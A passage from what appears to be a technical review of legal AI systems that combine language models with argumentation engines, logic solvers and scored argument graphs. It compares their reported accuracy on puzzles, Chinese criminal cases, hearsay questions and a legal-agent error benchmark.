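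A and B rebut each other. Under the last-link principle, ASPIC+ compares Rule 1 with Rule 5. Rule 5 is preferred, so only B's attack succeeds. The grounded extension contains B but not A, so the answer is yes.

That answer depends on the principle used. The *weakest-link* principle compares the defeasible rules used anywhere in the two arguments. The puzzle doesn't rank Rule 1 against Rule 4, so under this principle neither argument would be stronger, each would defeat the other, and the answer would be "unknown". Models working alone often do worse under weakest-link. Deveci and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of their problems under last-link and 71.8% under weakest-link, although the two sets contained different problems.

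The trace also shows how a model's mistake can go unnoticed. If the model failed to supply the colour of the Japanese flag, A would not be created, but the answer would still be yes. If it missed Rule 4 instead, B would not be created and the answer would change to no.

According to Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, LLM-ASPIC+ uses the grounded extension to guide a final language model, so the engine doesn't entirely determine the verdict here either. They did not run LLM-ASPIC+, but they tested a similar last step in their own fact-checking system. Its arguments are web passages, and when two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other.

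On one dataset, the final model was right 78.2% of the time when given only the passages. Adding the list of accepted passages lowered this to 76.7%, while adding both the list and the credibility scores raised it to 80.3%. These differences are small. On 73% of that dataset's questions, the grounded extension contained every passage, so the list added no information.

### How much the engine helps on BoardgameQA

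LLM-ASPIC+ solved 87.1% of the puzzles that need two steps of reasoning and 82.6% of those that need three. The significance of these scores depends on how well models do without an engine.

Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, tested five models on 200 BoardgameQA puzzles, with and without a different engine, a solver for *answer set programming* (ASP). ASP is a relative of Prolog in which "not C" again means that the program cannot derive C. The model writes an ASP program, the solver runs it, and the model then accepts the output or revises the program.

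| Model | Model alone | With the ASP solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.0% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8% | 96.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.0% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.3% | 44.0% |

On average, the solver lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 82.4%. Most of the loss came from DeepSeek-V3, the only one of the five models without a reasoning mode, which wrote poor programs and couldn't repair them. Three of the four reasoning models improved.

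Since then, the puzzles have become too easy to be a very useful test. Deveci and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scores 92.8% on the full BoardgameQA test set without an engine. LLM-ASPIC+'s figures cover particular depths, so the comparison isn't exact, but accuracy on BoardgameQA is no longer a good reason to use an engine.

BoardgameQA also leaves out much of what makes legal conflicts difficult. Its puzzles specify which rule takes priority, while the parties in court often argue about that. Ishay and Lee suspect that models do well on BoardgameQA because they can learn a routine for applying the given priorities. The puzzles date from 2023 and may also be in the training data.

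The solver helped far more on another benchmark, which tests whether a conclusion holds under every way of resolving the conflicts or under at least one. Average accuracy rose from 59.0% to 90.5% on the first kind of question and from 52.9% to 81.0% on the second. A solver can routinely compare every possible resolution, which is laborious for a language model.

Ishay and Lee also replaced ASP with SMT, the kind of engine L4L uses. When given no reference material for either language, the models averaged 82.1% on BoardgameQA with ASP and 60.1% with SMT. The SMT versions answered "unknown" on 72.5% of the puzzles, but that was the correct answer for only about a third. SMT has no direct way to express "A if B, unless C" so that C counts as false until it is proved. Programmers who use SMT for law have to add such assumptions by hand.

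### One drug case in L4L

L4L does build them in. In *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) show how the system, which they also call L4M, handles the case of Gong Qiang, a repeat offender. A buyer named Luo sent Gong 1,000 yuan over WeChat, and Gong delivered two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets of another drug, magu.

The first stage takes place before any case arrives. A language model converts each article of the Chinese criminal code into logic. An article has a condition that fixes when it applies at all, and each of its clauses adds a narrower condition and a range of penalties:

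article condition ∧ clause condition → prohibited ∧ penalty within the clause's range

Every field in these conditions, such as the defendant's age or the quantity of drugs, has a default value in case the text doesn't mention it.

In the second stage, two agents read the same case description. The prosecution agent, instructed to maximise conviction, picks out the earlier drug convictions and the new offence within five years. The defence agent, instructed to maximise acquittal, picks out the small quantity, a full confession, a signed plea agreement and voluntary compensation. Both propose Article 347 on drug trafficking. The prosecution adds Article 65 on recidivism, and the defence adds Article 67, under which a confession is a mitigating factor.

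The third stage turns these findings into values for the statutes' fields and discards any that don't match a field. Z3 then checks each article against the remaining facts. Articles 65, 67 and 347 pass. Both agents also proposed Articles 64 and 356, but the published trace doesn't show what happened to them. For Article 347, the program tries the clauses in order, starting with the harshest, and stops at the first one that is consistent with the facts.

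| Clause of Article 347 | Penalty | Z3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Large quantity or severe circumstances | 15 years, life or death | Inconsistent |
| Medium quantity (10 to 50 grams of methamphetamine) | More than 7 years | Inconsistent |
| Small quantity, serious circumstances | 3 to 7 years | Inconsistent |
| Small quantity, no such circumstances | Up to 3 years | Consistent |

In the fourth stage, a "judge" model writes the verdict. It sentenced Gong to two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan, whereas the real court gave him one year and two months and a fine of 11,000 yuan. Both prison terms fall within the solver's range, so the range was too wide to rule out the model's error.

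The solver's test is also weaker than the entailment test in the contract experiments, because L4L accepts a clause if it *can* be true together with the facts. If the field for circumstances had no value, Z3 could satisfy the harshest clause by treating the circumstances as severe, and the program would stop there, at a sentence of 15 years or more. The default values prevent this, so the result depends on them as much as on the statutes.

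### How well L4L did

Chen and colleagues sampled cases from a set of 11,200 Chinese criminal judgments. They scored each system on the provisions it selected and on the difference in months between its sentence and the court's. *Specific* provisions define offences such as drug trafficking, while *general* provisions cover matters such as recidivism and confession. A sentence is *valid* if it is consistent with the facts and falls within the range of every provision the system selected.

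| System | F1, general provisions | F1, specific provisions | Sentencing error, own provisions | Sentencing error, correct provisions supplied | Valid sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4L | 0.35 | 0.75 | 17.3 months | 12.1 months | 94.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.69 | 16.0 months | 16.3 months | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.70 | 24.7 months | 20.5 months | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 19.6 months | 14.9 months | 64.3% |
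| GPT-4o with retrieval | 0.15 | 0.65 | 25.3 months | 24.1 months | 93.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.06 | 0.32 | 28.6 months | 26.4 months | 94.0% |

(The table omits two Chinese legal models, which led on none of these measures.)

L4L was clearly better at selecting general provisions and somewhat better at selecting specific ones. Its advantage in sentencing is less convincing. When each system used the provisions it had selected itself, as it would have to in practice, Claude 4 Sonnet's sentences were closer to the court's than L4L's were. The solver should most directly improve the share of valid sentences, but L4L's share was almost the same as that of o4-mini, the model L4L uses after the first stage.

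Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn to measure what each contributes. Without the defence agent, the F1 score on general provisions fell to 0.30 and the sentencing error rose to 20.0 months. Without Z3, the score fell to 0.15 and the error rose to 25.3 months. However, the three figures reported for the version without Z3 are identical to those for GPT-4o with retrieval, so they probably come from the same run. If they do, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from Z3, because that baseline also lacks the prosecution and defence agents.

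In a further test, they inserted a legally relevant fact into a case, such as the defendant's surrender, and measured what share of the affected provisions each system found. L4L found 56.3% and DeepSeek V3 found 55.9%. The scoring did not penalize systems for adding irrelevant provisions.

A similar system did much better on US tax law. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) describes SOLAR, which turns a tax statute into rules and a calculation program, then revises both until they produce the right answer for every training case. SOLAR raised the average accuracy of models without a reasoning mode from 18.8% to 76.4%. Reasoning models reached 87.0% without it, so its main advantage was making cheaper models usable for the task. Sadowski and Chudziak deliberately left defeasible reasoning out of the encoding. They could do so because calculating a tax bill involves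 many rules but little dispute about them.

### Past cases in AAM-CBR

AAM-CBR, which Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested on credit-card applications, also leaves the outcome to a symbolic engine. Its graph of past cases includes a default outcome, which precedents with the opposite result can attack. The default stands if it is in the grounded extension. A precedent counts only if the language model classifies the new case as having all of that precedent's factors.

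GPT-4o's results varied greatly with how many of the ten possible factors were present in the new case. In each cell, the first figure is for a default of rejection and the second is for a default of approval. The last column shows results for the better of two prompts in each situation.

| Factors in the new case | AAM-CBR | Best single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24% / 46% | 64% / 60% |
| 8 | 74% / 66% | 52% / 62% |
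| 10 | 98% / 96% | 28% / 80% |

The single prompts got worse in most of these comparisons as the number of factors grew, but the model's task within AAM-CBR also became easier. If a new case has six of the ten factors, only about 6% of possible precedents are relevant to it, and the models tended to label irrelevant precedents as relevant. If it has all ten factors, every precedent is relevant, so this mistake is impossible. Part of AAM-CBR's improvement therefore comes from the design of the test.

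An example from Fungwacharakorn and colleagues shows how much damage a single wrong judgment could do. An applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. In one precedent, the bank rejected someone with a limited credit history. In another, it approved someone with a limited credit history and a low income who had held a stable job for years. The second precedent is irrelevant because the new applicant has neither the low income nor the stable job. The default is rejection, so the applicant is rejected.

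If the model marks the second precedent as relevant anyway, it searches that precedent only for the new applicant's factors and finds just the limited credit history. The program then contains an approval based on that factor alone. This approval attacks the default and is not itself attacked, so the answer becomes approval.

### What each engine can report

An argumentation engine can report which argument lost, which one defeated it, and why. In the halibut puzzle, argument A lost to argument B because Rule 5 outranks Rule 1. Someone who disagrees knows to contest either that ranking or one of the steps in B.

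*ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a tool that presents such results in ordinary language as a game between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when that argument is in the grounded extension. Here the proponent would present A, the opponent would answer with B, and the proponent would have no reply. The tool uses a formalism closely related to ASPIC+, but the same game works for any graph under grounded semantics.

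An SMT solver instead reports any inconsistency among the constraints, and Z3 can also return an *unsat core*, a minimal set of constraints that conflict. If the prosecution in Gong's case had insisted on the clause for serious circumstances, the core would contain that clause's condition and the fact that there were no serious circumstances. A lawyer could see from this that the clause doesn't fit the recorded facts, but not whether the clause or the record was wrong.

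In L4L, a language model receives the core and has to revise or drop the conflicting statements, for up to three rounds. This is risky in an adversarial setting, where a conflict may be a real dispute between the parties. If the prosecution says that Gong confessed only after his arrest and the defence says that he turned himself in, dropping one statement makes the constraints consistent without settling who is right.

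Other disputes never reach the solver. Gong's recidivism counts against him and his confession counts in his favour. Both articles apply, so the constraints are consistent and the solver finds no conflict. But a lawyer in this case would mostly argue about how much weight the recidivism and the confession should each get.

### An exception that nobody encoded

If Rule 5 were missing from the puzzle, LLM-ASPIC+ would accept A, because nothing would attack it. The final language model might mention an exception it learned in training, but the formal check would not have covered that exception. BoardgameQA can't test this, because its puzzles involve relations that no model has background knowledge about, such as debts between halibuts and lions.

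L4L handles the problem differently, and in one respect worse, because its third stage discards a fact as irrelevant when an article has no field for it. This seems to have happened in Gong's case, where the defence agent found the plea agreement and the compensation, but the formal facts include only the confession. It is impossible to tell whether the plea agreement and compensation explain the court's shorter sentence, but a defence lawyer would certainly want the judge to consider them.

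The defence agent at least recorded these facts. A program could compare the agents' findings with the formal facts and show a lawyer any finding that matched no field. This would take little effort and would reveal some of the missing exceptions, but not those that depend on facts neither agent noticed.

The default values can also hide missing facts. For Article 347, the default is that the defendant is at least 18. If a description doesn't mention that the defendant is 17, L4L treats them as an adult and reports no uncertainty, so the exception for minors does not apply even if it is encoded correctly.

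Once someone notices a missing exception, an argumentation system needs only one new rule, whereas in L4L the encoder has to change the condition of the existing clause and choose another default.

### Better answers and detected faults

These systems all take a set of facts and produce an answer, so their scores measure how often the answer is right. A person who relies on a legal argument needs to check an existing argument for faults. Running L4L on the same facts and comparing conclusions would miss the flaw in an argument that reaches the right conclusion for a bad reason, as Brack's memo would if Brack had acquired the method lawfully.

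L4L's filter for provisions comes closest to fault detection, since it removes any article whose conditions the recorded facts don't meet. This probably explains why the court had applied 31% of the general provisions L4L selected, compared with 17% for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best. But the court had not applied the other 69%, so passing the filter is weak evidence that a citation is correct.

The filter can't add a provision that neither agent proposed. L4L found only 40% of the general provisions that the courts applied, compared with 41% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 45% for DeepSeek V3 on their own. These provisions often raise or lower a sentence, so many of the ones L4L missed are defeaters.

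Ishay and Lee measured more directly how far to trust a pass by counting, across all their benchmarks, how often a model accepted a solver's output that was wrong. The rate was 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, between 8% and 14% for the other reasoning models, and 37.3% for DeepSeek-V3. Most of these problems were logic puzzles and planning tasks with complete instructions, so the rates for legal texts could easily be higher.

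ValidArgLLM, a system by Galitsky, takes reasoning that a model has already written, translates it into a defeasible logic program, and uses a solver to test the conclusion. It is meant to flag contradictions and unsupported steps, such as a diagnosis incompatible with a patient's lab results.

Researchers could measure fault detection in law by giving such a system pairs of arguments that reach the same correct conclusion, one sound and one with a planted fault. They would then count the faults it catches and the sound arguments it wrongly flags. L4L's altered cases could supply some of the material. Each case records which provisions became applicable when a fact was added, so an argument that cited only the old provisions would contain a known omission.

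## Scored argument graphs in legal disputes

In Gong's case, L4L's solver could not weigh his recidivism against his confession. Scored argument graphs, technically called *quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks*, are designed for this kind of weighing. Each argument has a strength between 0 and 1, and it can support another argument as well as attack it. A person or a language model gives each argument a starting score, and a formula then adjusts that score based on the arguments that support or attack it.

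### The DF-QuAD formula

Much of this work uses DF-QuAD, a formula that Antonio Rago and others published in 2016. Suppose an argument has the starting score v₀ and attackers with strengths a₁, …, aₙ. The combined strength of the attackers is

vₐ = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ),

or 0 if there are none. The supporters' combined strength, vₛ, comes from the same formula. The argument's final strength σ is then

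- σ = v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) if vₛ ≥ vₐ
- σ = v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) if vₐ > vₛ

If support exceeds attack by 0.2, the argument's score moves a fifth of the way from its starting value to 1, or to 0 if attack exceeds support by the same amount. The program starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works up to the main claim.

In the earlier example of the insane buyer, with invented scores, the claim that the contract binds her starts at 0.5. The offer and acceptance support it with a strength of 0.8, and the psychiatrist's report attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6.

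| Change to the graph | Support | Attack | Final strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Nobody mentions the report | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The report appears twice, in different words | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| An argument of strength 0.5 attacks the report | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

Omitting the report raises the claim's score from 0.6 to 0.9, and a reader who sees only the 0.9 will think the case is stronger. Repeating the report lowers the score below 0.5 because the formula treats every argument as independent.

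The unchanged graph also gives a legally odd result. Under grounded semantics, an unanswered objection defeats the claim. Here nobody answers the report, yet the claim that the contract binds the buyer still scores 0.6. A court might reach that result because it doubted the report, but not because the offer and acceptance were especially clear. In DF-QuAD, however, clearer evidence of acceptance offsets evidence of insanity.

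### ArgLLMs

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, combined these graphs with language models. Their system, ArgLLMs, decides whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those.
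2. In a separate prompt, the model states how confident it is, from 0 to 100%, that each argument makes a compelling case.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the system answers "true" if this is above 0.5.

The prompt for the first step allows the model to answer "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument. A claim can therefore lack an attacker simply because the model didn't find one.

The claim's starting score is either 0.5 or the model's confidence in the claim. The table shows accuracy for the two strongest models, with one argument on each side.

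| Model and type of claim | Direct answer | Confidence alone | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, claim starts at model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, multi-step reasoning | 77% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

When the claim's starting score was 0.5, the graph was always less accurate than a direct answer. When the starting score was the model's confidence in the claim, the graph was about as accurate as that confidence alone. So most of the accuracy came from the model's confidence, and the arguments added little.

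### ACAL and its legal tests

*Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Explainable and Contestable Legal Reasoning* (Cao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes ACAL, which adapts ArgLLMs to law. A language model reads the question and picks agents from a pool of ten legal roles, such as prosecutor, public defender and legal analyst. The system retrieves statutes and case law, and each agent typically writes two to five arguments for or against the claim.

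A model then scores each argument against a rubric. An incorrect analysis gets 0.1 to 0.2, and one with authoritative citations and flawless logic gets 0.9 to 1.0. A model also labels which arguments support or attack one another.

When two opposing arguments have scores less than 0.2 apart, a model acting as a legal expert picks the stronger one. Cao and colleagues call this *clash resolution*. If an argument wins a share w of its clashes, its score changes by 0.15 × (2w − 1), which ranges from −0.15 if it loses them all to +0.15 if it wins them all.

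ACAL combines the scores using quadratic energy, a relative of DF-QuAD. Let E be the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers'. If E is positive, the claim's score moves a fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the way to 1, and if E is negative, it moves the same fraction of the way to 0. If the resulting score is between 0.49 and 0.51, a final judge model decides the case afresh. Otherwise, the answer is "yes" if the score is at least 0.5.

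A user can accept, reject, edit or add arguments, or suggest different strengths or links. The interface prompts the user to choose the kind of mistake they see from options that include a missing exception or defence. The program then recomputes the score and logs the change.

Cao and colleagues tested ACAL on two tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests for language models. The tasks are to decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay and whether a layperson's account of a problem belongs in the category "courts". The second task is closer to sorting by topic than to legal argument. The table gives accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

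| Method | Courts, Flash-Lite | Courts, Flash | Hearsay, Flash-Lite | Hearsay, Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 57.8% | 65.1% | 69.2% | 75.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69.3% | 72.3% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Retrieval of legal texts | 70.3% | 75.0% | 71.3% | 75.5% |
| Debate between three agents | 69.8% | 75.5% | 74.5% | 77.6% |
| ACAL | 70.8% | 75.5% | 74.5% | 76.7% |

ACAL beat every other method outright in only one column, by half a point. That lead depends on using 0.15 in the clash formula, a value Cao and colleagues chose because it worked best. With 0.10 or 0.20, ACAL would have scored 70.0% or 70.2%, just below retrieval. On a measure that gives both answers equal weight, ACAL came first in all four columns, but by at most 1.7 points.

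They also tested the system with parts removed, using Flash-Lite on the hearsay task. Without clash resolution and the final judge, the system was essentially an ArgLLM and scored 64.9%, worse than the simple prompt with examples. Adding back only clash resolution raised this to 72.8%. The improvement came from asking a model to compare arguments directly, which suggests that the arguments' original scores were poor.

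### Predicting the outcome of debates

Han and colleagues, whose fact-checking system appeared earlier, also compared methods on six debate datasets, including online arguments, Wikipedia deletion discussions and US Supreme Court cases. Given a transcript, a system had to predict the outcome, such as whether the petitioner won. Their own method, Qnt-Arg, differs from ArgLLMs in three ways:

- The arguments follow what each speaker in the transcript said.
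- Each argument gets one score for its validity and another for how well it bears on its target.
- The claim starts at the answer of a *decision model*, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of options.

| Method | All six datasets | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two levels of arguments | 64.64% | 65.20% |
| Direct answer | 74.38% | 77.00% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 75.62% | 81.60% |
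| Majority of five answers | 76.44% | 83.60% |
| Decision model alone | 76.99% | 76.60% |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels of arguments | 78.41% | 81.00% |

A one-level ArgLLM scored 65.69%. The test was somewhat unfair to ArgLLMs because the claim always started at 0.5, the weaker setting in the original experiments.

On the Supreme Court cases, asking the model five times and taking the most common answer beat Qnt-Arg by 2.6 points. The models may have memorized some of the outcomes, which would help every method. The party with the better arguments also doesn't always win, so none of these figures directly measures whether a system judges arguments correctly.

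Han and colleagues then changed two of Qnt-Arg's features to see where its gain came from.

| Starting score of the claim | One score per argument | Separate scores for validity and relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.37% | 74.75% |
| Decision model's answer | 76.72% | 78.41% |

Even the weakest version beat the ArgLLM by almost eight points, probably in large part because its arguments followed the real speakers. The next largest gain came from the starting score. But the decision model alone was right 76.99% of the time, so the complete graph added only 1.42 points, and the version with one score per argument was slightly less accurate than the decision model alone. The graph helped mainly when the decision model was unsure. When the model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

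Combining the scores by formula worked better than letting a language model decide from them, at least for the model Han and colleagues used, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its reasoning mode off. Given the same graph, scores and starting answer, the model was right only 75.07% of the time.

### The case for an answer that users can contest

Freedman and colleagues argue that accuracy does not measure the most important features of ArgLLMs. A model's prose explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In an ArgLLM, the program computes the verdict from the graph, so the graph shows exactly which arguments and scores produced the verdict.

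They also prove two guarantees for DF-QuAD. Raising the score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding a new one, never lowers the claim's final strength. Doing the same with an argument against the claim never raises it. A user who argues with a chatbot has no such guarantee. In one of their examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of a fallacious attacking argument with a score of 0.9. When a user lowered the score to 0.5, the verdict changed to "true".

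A scored argument graph has an advantage over a paragraph of prose because a lawyer can find the argument that changed the outcome and dispute it. But the graph explains only what happened after the model assigned the scores. It shows how 0.8 and 0.6 lead to 0.6, but not why the model gave the report 0.6. The guarantees cover the direction of a change but not its size, so an objection that ought to decide the case may barely move the score.

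### An objection that changed nothing

This happens in the example that Cao and colleagues use to illustrate ACAL. A surgeon, Bruce, told a nurse after an operation that he thought he had made a mistake. The question is whether this statement is hearsay when someone offers it to prove that Bruce committed malpractice.

Three arguments support treating Bruce's statement as hearsay, mainly because he made it out of court and it is offered to prove that what he said is true. Two arguments oppose this, one of them on the grounds that the statement is being used against the party who made it. Such a statement is not hearsay under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, yet the model gave this argument 0.45, the lowest score of the five.

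The user accepts all five arguments and adds a clearer version of the same objection, which enters at 0.58. It loses its one clash, so its score drops to 0.43. The claim ends at 0.93, and ACAL answers that the statement is hearsay. (LegalBench asks only about the general definition of hearsay, so this may be the expected label, but a lawyer who relied on it would be wrong about the rule.)

A higher score for the user's objection would not have helped. After the clashes, the three supporters score 0.87, 0.65 and 0.95, and the other two attackers score 0.68 and 0.45. Counting only direct links to the claim, E is 0.91 and the claim's strength is 0.73. Links among the arguments presumably account for the rest of the claim's 0.93 strength, since arguments on the same side reinforce one another. If the objection had the maximum score of 1.0, E would still be 0.34 and the claim's strength would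 be 0.55.

(The published scores also contain an apparent error. The strongest supporter gains 0.15 although the example lists no clash for it.)

To change the answer, the user would have to reject some of the supporting arguments, even though the facts they rely on are true. In ASPIC+, the rule about a party's own statements would undercut the inference from those facts to "hearsay". If no argument countered that rule, the hearsay claim would stay out of the grounded extension, however many arguments supported it.

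### Who sets the scores

The evidence on how well language models score arguments is mixed. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of obtaining the scores in ArgLLMs. Asking the model directly for a number was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 configurations. But the study used small models and judged each method by the final verdicts, which can be right even when individual scores are wrong.

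*Belief Engine* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.089 between a language model's scores for 97 short arguments and people's ratings of their quality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A classifier reached 0.720 on a nearly identical set. Neither figure is much evidence of legal force, because a well-written argument can rest on a repealed statute. *ART* (2026) argues that scores given in isolation are inconsistent and proposes having a model compare arguments in pairs instead. ACAL's gain from clash resolution fits this view, but in the hearsay example the comparison worsened the score of a correct objection.

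If the model's scores are unreliable, users could correct them, but nobody has a standard for the correct score. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a user can get a desired result. Its algorithm adjusts the weights of a graph's attacks and supports until the claim reaches a target score. In the paper's first experiment, which used only targets that some set of weights could produce, the algorithm succeeded on every randomly generated graph.

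In the contract example, the score can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, depending on the weights. This flexibility is useful for matching film recommendations to a user's taste. But in a lawsuit, the buyer and the seller could each find weights that make them win, and the graph would not show whose weights were right.

System designers also decide how much a user's objection counts. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a system for classifying industrial data in which every argument a reviewer adds starts at 0.85. Under that rule, the objection about Bruce would have started well above 0.58. In *Glassbox* (2026), a user can edit a scored map of a model's reasoning, but the model may keep its original map if it gives a justification. A lawyer should know who has the final say in a system before relying on its score.

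Contesting a graph achieves more when the correction carries over to other cases and someone can test it. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, built general graphs from clinical guidelines for brain tumours and applied them to 360 invented patients. For one patient, the system ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly, so they adjusted some scores in the general graph and clarified the descriptions of two facts the model had failed to extract. The share of recommendations matching the reference labels then rose from 80% to 88% across all the patients.

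The researchers chose the case and the edits themselves, and the same model had matched almost 88% of the labels without a graph. Still, they could use the reference labels to check that their edits were improvements, which a user who adjusts the scores in a single dispute cannot do. A legal version could use decided cases as the reference labels. A lawyer could add an omitted exception to the graph for a statute, and a program could check whether the graph then reproduces more of the courts' decisions.

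Scores would still suit only some legal questions, such as how far Gong's confession should reduce his sentence. That is a matter of degree, and a graph that weighs the confession against his record at least makes the weighing visible. But a rule settles whether Bruce's statement is hearsay once it is clear that he is a party and that the other side is using his words against him, and no number of well-written arguments about the general definition should outweigh that rule.

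## Confused doctrines and omitted exceptions

A language model can check an answer without an argumentation engine if an expert has written down which legal concept governs the question and which exceptions matter. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a benchmark built from 3,414 questions of Chinese law. It tests agents, meaning language models that search for statutes and cases and work through a problem in several steps.

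They distinguish 27 types of error. Nineteen are *substantive*, meaning that the agent gets the law or the facts wrong. The other eight are *process* errors, such as misreading a search result. Four of the substantive types cover confused doctrines and omitted exceptions:

| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual confusion | The agent takes one legal concept for another, so all its reasoning follows the wrong branch | Treating a misunderstanding as fraud |
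| Element misstatement | The concept is right, but one of its conditions is wrong | Adding a requirement of fault |
| Exception omission | The agent leaves out an exception or defence that decides the case | Ignoring force majeure in a claim for breach of contract |
| Doctrinal position confusion | The agent mixes rival theories or switches between them | Calling the same contract "not yet formed" and later "void" |

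Most unsupported inferences are a type of process error called *syllogism error*. For example, a statute requires intent and the facts show only negligence, but the agent concludes that there was intent.

### One contract and its checklist

In one question, a company forbids its salesman, Xiao Zhang, to sign contracts worth more than 500,000 yuan. He signs one for one million yuan in the company's name and stamps it with its seal. The client had checked with the finance department, which confirmed his position but didn't mention the limit. Is the contract valid?

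It is, under the doctrine of *apparent agency*, which protects a client who reasonably believed that the agent had authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned reference answers like this one into checklists, which legal experts then corrected. These are the main entries on doctrine for Zhang's case:

| Part of the checklist | Entry |
|---|---|
| Correct concept | Apparent agency |
| Concept to avoid | Ordinary unauthorised agency |
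| Required elements | Appearance of authority, good faith, reasonable reliance |
| Elements often added by mistake | Fault by the client or the company |
| Exception to mention | No apparent agency if the client acts in bad faith |
| Consequence | The contract binds the company, which may recover its losses from Zhang |

A model judge receives the question, the reference answer, the checklist and a record of everything the agent did. It answers yes or no for each type of error and quotes the passage at fault. The three invented answers below show how its instructions apply.

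- "Zhang exceeded his authority, so the contract has no effect until the company approves it." This is conceptual confusion, because the whole answer follows the rule on unauthorised agency. The judge should also flag the wrong consequence, so one mistake counts as at least two errors.
- "This is apparent agency, which requires the company to have been at fault." This is an element misstatement.
- "This is apparent agency, so the contract is valid." The answer never mentions bad faith, but the judge should not flag an omitted exception. Its instructions allow that only if the exception decides the case, the agent ignores it completely, and the final answer is wrong as a result.

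If the finance department had told the client about the limit, the third answer would be wrong. The judge should then flag the omission, provided someone had written a new reference answer and checklist for the changed facts.

The strict rule on exceptions makes sense for a benchmark, since an answer shouldn't have to list irrelevant exceptions. But a lawyer who relies on the third answer gets no warning that it depends on what the client knew.

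### What the list of exceptions replaces

The expert's list of exceptions does the work that encoded defeaters do in a formal system. In ASPIC+, an encoder could write the doctrine as

appearance of authority ∧ reasonable reliance ⇒ the contract binds the company

and add an undercutter that applies when the client knew of the limit. The program would then reject the argument for the contract as soon as someone entered that fact, with no new answer key.

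| | Checklist | Encoded rules |
|---|---|---|
| What an expert prepares | A reference answer and a list for each question | Rules and exceptions for each doctrine |
| What each new argument needs | A model judge | A translation into the program's symbols |
| What it misses | Exceptions that are not on the list or do not change the answer | Exceptions that nobody encoded, and facts lost in translation |

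Two experts spent 170 to 250 hours on all the annotation, including the checklists, or three to four and a half minutes per question. That is very little time to review nineteen types of error, even though many questions came with answers or grading criteria. However, three legal experts later agreed with 94% of the checklist entries they examined.

No comparable figure exists for encoding the same doctrines. Encoding takes more thought than writing a checklist because it requires decisions that a checklist doesn't. Zhang's checklist, for instance, lists good faith as a required element and bad faith as an exception. A model judge can work with both, but an encoder has to decide whether the client must prove good faith or the company must prove bad faith. The choice matters when the evidence is balanced.

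A more basic limitation is that the checklist requires a verified solution to the dispute. A lawyer reviewing a new brief would have much less need to check the model's argument if they already had one. Reviewers can apply encoded rules to disputes that nobody has solved yet. They could also apply a standing list of exceptions for each doctrine to these disputes, which would work much like the critical questions in the next section.

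### How often the agents went wrong

The table gives results for seven of the eighteen systems. ReAct is a general method in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. LawThinker is a framework for legal tasks with a second pass for verification, and LRAS is a family of small models trained for legal search.

| System | At least one substantive error | At least one process error | Share of substantive error types found |
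|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ReAct | 87.9% | 61.7% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, LawThinker | 88.1% | 62.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4, ReAct | 90.3% | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4, LawThinker | 90.0% | 46.2% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, ReAct | 87.5% | 74.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LawThinker | 94.4% | 93.1% | 35.5% |
| LRAS, 14B | 90.9% | 58.0% | 31.1% |

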